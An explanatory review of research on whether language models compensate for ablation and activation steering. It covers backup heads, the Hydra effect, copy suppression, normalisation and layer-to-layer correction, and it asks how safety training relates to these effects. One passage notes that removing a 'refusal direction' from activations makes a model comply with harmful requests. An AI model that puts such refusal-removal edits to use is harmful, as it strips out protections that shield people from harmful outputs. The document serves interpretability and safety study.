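# Do Language Models Compensate for Changes to Their Activations? Self-Repair, Safety Training and the Limits of Steering

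## What it means to perturb a model and for the model to compensate

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities through dozens of layers, and at each layer and token position it produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Anyone who has the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, can change activations while the model runs. Researchers do this to find out which parts of a model matter for a task, developers to push a model towards or away from some behaviour, and attackers to stop it from refusing harmful requests. A perturbation is any such change made from outside the model.

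People who perturb a model generally expect its output to change by a predictable amount. But the later layers take the altered activation as input, and what they compute from it may offset part of the change, so the output changes less than expected. Whether this should be called compensation and whether it is related to the model's safety training are separate questions, but both depend on how a model constructs its output.

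### How a transformer builds its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write a layer as two additions. With h for the stream as it enters the layer, they are:

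u = h + Attn(h)

h(next) = u + MLP(u)

Over n layers, the final stream z is therefore one long sum:

z = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here a₁ is what the attention part of the first layer adds, m₁ is what its MLP adds, and so on up the stack.

Attention carries information from one token position to another. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, usually into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result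 by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width.

The model also rescales the stream before each of these steps and once more at the end. A common form of this normalisation, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out in full, divides z by the root mean square of its entries:

s = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d)

A learned gain then multiplies each entry, and a last matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. That score is the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability relative to the other tokens. If w is the vector that the last matrix holds for some token, with the gain folded in, then

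logit = w · z / s

Because z is a sum, the logit is also a sum as long as s is fixed, and each head and MLP contributes its own term. That term is the component's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect of a change as how far the output moves when all other components are held at their values from the unperturbed run. The total effect is how far the output moves when later components can react to the change. If they compensate, the total effect differs from the direct effect.

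### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with a reference value. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the experimenter compares some measure of performance with and without the replacement. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, distinguish three choices of reference value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a batch of text, and resample ablation uses the component's output on some other, unrelated text. The choice can affect the measured damage. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers receive in ordinary use, so part of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Resampled outputs are realistic, but they carry information about the wrong text, and the damage varies between draws, so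 experimenters average over many.

A finer kind of ablation leaves the components in place and removes one direction from the stream:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

Here d is a vector of length one, and d·h measures how far h extends along it. After the subtraction h′ has no extent along d at all, and everything at right angles to d is as it was. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), for instance, h′ = (0, 4). Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe how to make such a removal permanent. Since the operation is linear, one can apply it once to every matrix W that adds to the stream,

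W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

and from then on the model runs as if someone were removing d at every layer. An edit of this kind sits in the weights, where further training can reach it.

Steering adds something instead:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v sets the direction of the push and α its strength. Experimenters usually apply it at one chosen layer and keep it on for every token the model generates. The commonest way to find v is a difference of means. One collects prompts that bring out a behaviour and prompts that do not, runs the model on both, records the activation at the same layer and position each time (Glass and colleagues use the last token of the user's message), and subtracts one average from the other:

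v = mean(h, with the behaviour) − mean(h, without it)

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and, with luck, leaves the property of interest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, get a direction for gender from matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Comparing requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers gives a refusal direction, and removing that direction is a well-known way to make a model comply with harmful requests. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The experimenter then boosts a single feature.

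Barez and colleagues caution that even if one of these directions turns refusal on and off, it may not be the only way the model represents refusal. If the model still refuses some requests after d is removed, those refusals may have depended on something else from the start, in which case the model has not compensated.

To offset an ablation, a later layer has to supply what was removed, whereas to offset steering it has to cancel what was added, for example by adding a vector along −v. Steering with a long v also makes the whole stream longer, so s rises and normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, even if no head or MLP responds to v in particular. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this by rotating the activation towards a direction while keeping its length constant.

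### The stages of post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and developers do most of the teaching to refuse at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on prompts paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction. In preference optimization, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method, in which the developer fits a reward model to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The paper's own method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer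 relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. Reinforcement learning often follows as a last stage, with a fixed rule in place of human judgement. The training data in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, consist of mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program can check. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, and released checkpoints from along the way (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

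### Four things that "compensation" can mean

The weakest sense of compensation is passive robustness, in which the output hardly changes but no component takes on a new function. The perturbation may point in a direction that later layers barely use, or two heads may already have been doing the same work, so that one is enough. Researchers also describe activation plateaus, which are regions around a normal activation where small perturbations barely change the output. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) attributes robustness to "passive dynamics" that funnel activations towards regions where the model produces coherent text, and calls this process error correction. It compares the process to a dead trout, whose body shape makes it swim upstream in turbulent water without any muscle activity. The word "correction"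 in a paper's title therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is actively compensating.

Self-repair is the stronger claim that, within a single forward pass (the run from input text to next-token probabilities), a later component changes its output in a way that offsets part of the damage from an ablation. For example, a backup head may take over from the ablated head that normally performs the task. This happens before the model produces a token, so it isn't visible in the text.

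Recovery during generation takes longer and can be visible in the text. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a steered model that has gone off topic receives its own off-topic words as input. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studies answers in which the model breaks off with words like "wait, that's not right", starts again and does better while the steering vector is still on. The paper counts only these explicit restarts, though a model might also return to the subject without announcing it. Neither kind of recovery requires any layer to cancel v, since the model could be responding to the off-topic words it has already written rather than to the altered activations.

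The remaining sense concerns further training, which changes the model's weights. Glass and colleagues investigate whether ordinary fine-tuning might bring back a behaviour that an earlier edit removed. A developer can also aim for resistance directly through latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations during fine-tuning and trains the model to behave well anyway. In both cases the adjustment happens over many training updates, so the finished model may be robust without actively correcting for perturbations when it runs.

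### One number, several explanations

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a logit of 10.0 and the runner-up 5.0, and the scale factor s is 1. One head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the correct token and none on the runner-up. An experimenter sets that head's output to zero. If nothing else changed, the correct token's logit would fall to 8.0, but it falls only to 9.6.

Active repair would explain this. A later head that had contributed nothing to the correct token now contributes 1.6, and 8.0 + 1.6 = 9.6.

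Normalisation alone would explain the logit of 9.6 equally well. Suppose that every later head and MLP adds exactly what it added before, but that the ablated head's output was long and pointed in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Without it the stream is shorter, s drops from 1 to 5/6, and 8.0 divided by 5/6 is again 9.6. Rushing and Nanda describe normalisation as a "passive" part of the model for this reason. Holding s at its old value distinguishes the two explanations, because the logit then falls to 8.0 if the effect came from normalisation but stays at 9.6 if it came from active repair. The runner-up's logit also distinguishes them. Rescaling raises it from 5.0 to 6.0 and so narrows the correct token's lead to 3.6, whereas the backup head leaves it at 5.0 and the lead at 4.6.

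McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish self-repair from another possibility, which they call erasure. In the present example, a later MLP would have been subtracting 1.6 from the correct token's logit before the head was removed, cancelling most of the 2.0 that the head added. With the head gone, the MLP has nothing to cancel, so its −1.6 disappears too and the logit is again 9.6. The change in the MLP's output does reduce the effect of removing the head, but no component has taken over the head's work.

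### Three tests

The claim that safety training teaches models to compensate is thus a compound one, and each part of it needs its own evidence.

Later components must change what they do in response to the perturbation. Experimenters can check this by recording each component's output with and without the perturbation, or by freezing the later components and seeing whether the result differs. This rules out spare heads that were already doing the same work, and also normalisation if the experimenter holds s fixed. But the check alone is easy to pass, because almost any component's output changes when its input does. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) add a control in *Closed Gates Leak*. They remove what one layer has added to the stream, rerun the next layer, and measure how much of the next layer's output had opposed the missing contribution. Then they replace the contribution with a random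 vector of the same length and repeat the measurement. A layer that opposes both equally is damping whatever it receives, so we can learn little from its opposition about what the earlier layer had computed.

The change must also oppose the perturbation's effect. In the invented case it does, since +1.6 has the opposite sign to −2.0. But later components can also do worse because of an ablation and add to the harm, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage". Whether a response counts as opposition also depends on what is measured. A layer might restore the logit of one token and disturb a dozen others, and a steered model might return to its subject in the text while v remains at full strength in the stream.

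Lastly, the response must be stronger after post-training than before it. If a base model offsets the same perturbation just as well, the ability comes from pretraining, not safety training. The comparison is difficult because a vector computed on the assistant may fit the base model badly, the same α can be a larger push in one than in the other, and a base model that seldom refuses has little refusal to restore. The base model may also have already seen instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included such data and worked reasoning in the midtraining of Olmo 3, a late phase of base-model training, to prepare the model for later training. A difference between the base model and the assistant may therefore understate the effect of these data. A series of checkpoints from successive stages is a better comparison than a single pair, and so is a model that skips stages, such as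 Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

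## Ablation experiments: what happens when heads and layers are removed

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

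A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out most of this procedure. Three of them, the name mover heads, perform the last step. At the end of the sentence, they attend mostly to the indirect object and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Two others, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

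To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but loses the information about which name is the answer. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the model to fail. When they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, they found new ones and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight had resembled the name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer.

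*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the backup heads change what they contribute when the name movers are removed, or are spare capacity that does the same work all along. On the paper's prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the backup heads were frozen at their outputs from the intact run, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backup heads therefore do change what they contribute, and the model's performance depends on that change. Their direct effect had risen by 1.11, about twice the drop caused by freezing them, so other components presumably made up some of the loss. The original list of eight was also incomplete, or at least not the best one, because freezing the eight heads selected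 by the paper's own method instead lowered the logit difference by 0.90 rather than 0.57.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so that the rest learns to work without them. If so, self-repair would be a trained response to damage, and models trained without dropout shouldn't have it.

### The Hydra effect

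McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that called for factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

For each layer they compared the direct effect with the total effect on the likeliest token's logit. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of information they may need. On most prompts, and in most layers, it was smaller. To locate the difference they measured the direct effect of every later layer in both runs and added up the changes:

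compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the most likely token, pushed it down less once the attention layer promoting that token was gone. Together, the two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

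The compensatory effect thus adds self-repair and erasure together. McGrath and colleagues' toy model puts the difference between them into equations. Let u be the input and let a component x simply pass it on, so that x = u in the intact model. A later component f sees both, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

An experimenter now sets x to zero. The output will stay the same if f is an eraser,

f(x, u) = −x

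and it will also stay the same if f is a backup:

f(x, u) = 0 when x = u, and u otherwise

With u = 2 the values are:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, x ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the total effect of the ablation is zero and f rises by 2, so we can't use either number to tell the eraser from the backup. The cases differ in the intact model, where y is 0 with the eraser and 2 with the backup. In real models, a later MLP may cancel only part of what an attention layer adds. The 70% restoration that McGrath and colleagues report includes a good deal of such erasure, particularly for the deeper layers.

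They conclude that their results disprove the dropout hypothesis. A safer conclusion is that self-repair doesn't require dropout, since dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2. They conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which gives an advantage to networks that can cope with the loss. They call this natural dropout. They had no evidence for it, and a finding in GPT-2 soon suggested a more mundane explanation for part of the self-repair.

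### Heads that suppress what earlier heads copy

The finding concerned the two negative name movers, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

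The head's weights show how it works. Its query comes from the residual stream at the current position, which by layer 10 already contains a provisional prediction. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a stream that predicts a given token produces a query that matches that same token best, so the head attends to earlier occurrences of the token the model is currently predicting. The head's output then lowers the logit of the token it attends to. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token is among the ten whose logits fall most.

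The head will therefore weaken if nothing predicts the token. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, which makes the negative heads attend to "Mary" and push down its logit. McDougall and colleagues replaced the part of the negative heads' input that came from the name movers with activations from sentences about other people. The preference for "Mary" over "John" in the two heads' attention almost disappeared, falling to 0.08 in L10H7 and 0.0006 in L11H10. Ablating the name movers thus removes both the heads that promote the right answer and most of the suppression acting against it.

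To measure this effect, McDougall and colleagues divided each later head's change in direct effect by the total change over all later heads. A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.7 counts as +0.8 of repair, just as a head that goes from 0 to 0.8 does. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These heads are useful in undamaged models because they stop the model from being too confident about repeating itself; removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open why such heads form. But if training on ordinary text favors them, this part of self-repair does not require training the model to withstand damage.

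The rest came largely from backup heads, whose attention responds in the opposite way. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it. It is less clear what they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly encodes the predicted name, most backup heads hardly reacted, so some other part of that output must control them.

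*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tests Pythia-410M, an open model from a family often used in this kind of research, by removing ten retrieval heads one after another. These heads copy information from earlier in the text. As more of them are removed, copy suppression fades almost to nothing and the net response of the backup heads grows. A second experiment leaves the retrieval heads running and deletes their contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads then suppress less, as one would expect if they read the retrieval heads' output directly, but the backup heads barely change or contribute slightly less. Whatever triggers the backup heads seems to reach them through other components.

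### Self-repair on ordinary text

All of this could be peculiar to a few kinds of sentence. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured self-repair on one million tokens of the Pile, the broad text collection on which Pythia-1B learned to predict text. They resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose the head's direct effect is 0.5. Its replacement output comes from unrelated text and has almost no direct effect on the correct token's logit, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's original direct effect. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head's original direct effect. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2,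 which is the downstream breakage described in the previous section.

Many heads in the later layers showed positive self-repair, in Pythia models of several sizes and also in GPT-2 and Llama-7B. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda used the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, because most heads matter for only a few tokens and the rest would mostly add noise. Repair was usually partial, and it was erratic. The model might compensate well for the loss of a head on one token and not at all on the next, and on some tokens it did better without the head. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the head's contribution to a token was not clearly related to how much its removal worsened the prediction. The 70% from the Chinchilla experiment summarises whole-layer ablations on one kind of prompt, so it shouldn't be taken as a constant of language models.

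Some of the repair happened even when Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in the last layer of a Pythia model. These models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, so no other component comes after such a head, and only the final normalisation can respond. If S is the scale factor in the intact run and S′ the one after ablation, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and removing the head makes the residual stream slightly shorter, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.50, so the 2% change in scale produces self-repair of 0.23, nearly half of the head's direct effect.

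But rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. A runner-up with a logit of 9 goes up by 0.18, so the correct token's lead shrinks from 3 to 2.55. With the scale held fixed, it would have shrunk to 2.50. Normalisation therefore restores 0.23 of the correct token's logit but only 0.05 of its lead. This matters when comparing studies, because Rushing and Nanda measure the logit of one token, whereas Wang and colleagues measure the difference between the logits of two.

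The stream usually gets shorter when a head is removed, because the output of a head that helps predict the right token tends to point the same way as the outputs of the other components predicting it. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they warn against treating that average as precise.

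The later heads and MLPs account for the rest of the self-repair, and in the last MLP layer a few neurons do much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one of Llama-7B's late heads, the most helpful of that layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In most of the models they examined, these neurons were typically erasers, meaning that they lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The most helpful neurons varied between tokens. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons' effects also changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

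Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation for self-repair, which they call iterative inference. On this account, the stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer reduces whatever error is left in it. If an earlier head has already removed an error, a later head with the same ability has nothing to correct, but if the earlier head is missing, the later one corrects the error instead. In support, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small start moving names when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input.

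They mention, as a point against it, an impression that induction heads, which continue a sequence the text has begun to repeat, don't get repaired. Later measurements raise some doubt about this, but they are weak evidence for repair. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating a model's five strongest induction heads destroys between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repeated text, depending on the model, with the lowest figures for GPT-2 medium and large. Small losses can also occur without repair. In Pythia-2.8B, 443 of the 1,024 heads are involved in the behaviour, so removing five may do little damage even if the others work exactly as before.

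### Is the repair an artefact?

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but the result about normalisation made them doubt this. An ablation puts a model into an internal state that perhaps no text could produce, and training has not prepared the later layers for such states. The apparent repair might be an accident of how those layers respond. Normalisation is one such accident, since it rescales every residual stream whether or not anything has been ablated. With zero ablation, this rescaling sometimes even raised the correct token's logit when a helpful head was removed from the last layer of Pythia-160M.

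Resample ablation answers part of the objection. McGrath and colleagues prefer it to replacing activations with zeros because its replacement vectors are realistic. If self-repair were a reaction to abnormal vectors, it should disappear under resampling, but it doesn't. Measuring self-repair over a million tokens of varied text addresses a separate concern, that the Mary and John prompt templates happen to suit backup heads.

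But resampling makes only the replaced part realistic. If one head's output comes from a recipe and the rest of the residual stream comes from a court report, there may be no input that produces both. Rushing and Nanda accept that ablations always have this problem to some degree. They recommend staying close to normal activations and freezing the normalisation, though neither removes the problem.

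Gong and colleagues tested whether later heads merely react to being disturbed, in which case any equally severe disturbance should make the same heads more important. From 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's output. After removing each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became. With the name movers removed, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the matched sets removed, this fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Freezing the normalisation raised the figure for the name movers from 94% to 98%.

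So the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, which a general malfunction probably wouldn't cause them to do. This is the best evidence against the artefact objection, but it comes from one circuit in a small model. Over a wider set of twelve cases, Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measure of how much each head contributes to repair. The agreement was positive in eleven cases but weak, averaging 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

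Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the reaction is real and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. They asked models whether short factual statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In each of four models they found one or two MLP neurons, the core, that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They could then set the core to any value they liked. Call its strength λ, where +1 is the core's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They measured how much other, later components contributed to the correct verdict at each strength, and most of them followed a straight line:

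contribution = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. For one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. In an undisturbed run it contributes −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95, so it works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes −1.79, and at λ = −1 it contributes −0.63. The neuron opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal, so deleting the core raises its contribution by 1.16 without the neuron ever switching on. An experimenter who had only deleted the core would have called this rise self-repair.

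A true emergency backup's contribution would instead stay constant until the signal was nearly gone, and then rise. Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others to within about 9% of each component's range. All of these strengths lie between values that the core takes on real statements, so extreme inputs don't explain the relationship. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that they could test followed such a line, and all seven lines sloped downwards.

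This is compatible with the measurements of Gong and colleagues, although they describe dormant heads that wake up. They found that the heads' combined contribution rose gradually from 0.57 to 1.68 as they removed one, two and then three name movers, which is also a negative slope. A single deletion gives only two points, which fit either a switch or a slope. The dose account could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to a different λ for every prompt.

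Ahmad and colleagues go further and claim that this one mechanism explains self-repair in general, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. A single true-or-false task can't support so broad a claim. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components with a readable connection to words like "true" and "false", and the linear relationships no longer hold beyond λ = −1. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below the earlier 30%, but they changed the core's value instead of deleting it and say the low figure doesn't apply to deletions.

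The artefact objection is therefore partly right. After an ablation, later components do change their behaviour in a way that opposes its effect, and in the best-studied case the change depends on which heads are missing. But ablation can't show that the model has any machinery for dealing with damage, because components that ordinarily counteract one another, or contribute less when others contribute more, would produce the same results. Researchers can look for such components without ablating anything, by checking whether each layer of an undisturbed model opposes what the previous layer wrote.

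### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

GPT-2, the Pythia models, the Chinchilla-family model and the original Llama-7B are all base models, so everything the studies from 2022 to 2024 found must come from pretraining. Safety training can't be the origin of self-repair, though it might still strengthen it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, then repeated the measurements on the base version of each, using only statements that both versions judged correctly. The components that compensated most in the instruction-tuned models also compensated in the base models, though often less in absolute terms. At the strongest disturbance, for example, one neuron contributed 3.00 to the verdict in the instruction-tuned Mistral and 1.65 in the base version.

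However, post-training had also made the verdicts themselves far more decisive, in Mistral's case by a factor of seven, so there was more to lose. For three of the families Ahmad and colleagues give the compensation as a share of what the disturbance destroyed:

| Model family | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
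| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

In all three, the base model restores the larger share. This is more striking because Ahmad and colleagues identified the components in the instruction-tuned models, so any bias in the selection should have favoured those models.

The comparison has limits that matter for safety training. The prompts left out the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models normally receive, so these models weren't running quite as their developers intended. Base models can also already judge whether a statement is true reasonably well, but they seldom refuse requests, so refusal may be different. If post-training creates new components for refusing, it might also create backups for them, which an experiment on true-or-false judgments would not detect.

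## Undisturbed runs and small perturbations: how layers correct one another

### Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other

Ablation shows how a model responds to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, began instead with models running normally, with nothing added or removed. For each layer, they recorded the vector that its attention and MLP parts together add to the residual stream. They then compared the vectors of different layers by cosine similarity:

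cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If each layer only added information or reinforced what was already in the stream, we would expect values of zero or more. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, layers some distance apart fitted this expectation, but neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Suppose layer 10 writes a vector a, and layer 11 writes a vector of the same length whose cosine with a is −0.2. Layer 11 removes a fifth of what layer 10 wrote, and the rest of its output is at right angles to a.

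Patrawala and colleagues call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. They found it in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, where some neighbouring pairs have an average cosine of −0.4. The individual cosines form two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a small one near +0.1, so a few extreme tokens can't account for the effect. The researchers count any cosine below −0.1, the low point between the clusters, as a correction.

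Unrelated vectors would hardly ever have a cosine as low as −0.2. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine of two random vectors in it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. But this first null model overstates the result, because layers don't write in random directions. Between 500 and 800 directions account for 80% of the variance in a layer's output, so the cosines of unrelated outputs vary more than those of random vectors. Patrawala and colleagues therefore built a second null model by pairing each layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. The standard deviation rose to 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below zero and the typical −0.2 about six.

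Both null models treat neighbouring layers as independent, but they aren't, because they read almost the same stream. Something else in that stream might push their outputs apart without either layer responding to the other.

### What the next layer removes and what it reinforces

To test for direct dependence, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of layer i's contribution reached the next layer. With a for that contribution, the next layer received

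(stream before layer i) + (1 + α)a

At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 1 the contribution doubles, and at α = −1 it disappears. As α rose, the next layer's output turned further against a, with the cosine falling almost linearly. At α = −1 the cosine became positive, most clearly in the early layers, so the next layer supplied part of what was missing. This looks like the self-repair that follows an ablation, and the nearly linear trend resembles the lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted to single components. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole contribution creates a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the positive cosine may have a different cause from the correction.

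The experiment shows that a layer's output depends on the strength of the previous layer's contribution, but not that the layer responds to that contribution in particular. Showing this would require the control that Dam and Gopalakrishnan use, which replaces the contribution with a random vector of the same length. Patrawala and colleagues report no such control.

They do have another way to ask what the next layer removes. For a small change Δ in its input, a layer's output b changes approximately linearly:

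b(Δ) ≈ b + JΔ

J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Averaging J with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix, which has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. If the input grows by 1 along one of these eigenvectors, the layer adds λ along it, so the stream changes by 1 + λ in that direction. The layer cancels the change if λ = −1, leaves it alone if λ = 0, and amplifies it by half if λ = 0.5.

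Suppose layer i writes 2 units along an eigenvector with λ = −1 and 2 units along another with λ = 0.5. The next layer adds −2 along the first and +1 along the second, so the stream is left with 0 along the first and 3 along the second. The cosine between what the two layers wrote is −0.32. A moderately negative cosine can therefore arise when the next layer cancels one part of a contribution and reinforces another.

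This seems to be roughly what happens in Llama 3.1 8B. Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases in which the next layer opposed the previous one and looked at the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of each contribution. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, whereas in 50 cases without correction they formed a single peak at 0. So the next layer doesn't just turn down everything the previous layer wrote.

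But those 50 eigenvectors account for only a little over 15% of a contribution's variance, so we know less about the rest. An eigenvalue of −1 also doesn't show what the layer writes in other directions. A layer that moved information from one direction to another would erase it from the first, and this would probably look like a correction in the analysis. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, so the layer damps most directions, whether or not the previous layer has written anything there, and it would probably oppose many random vectors too.

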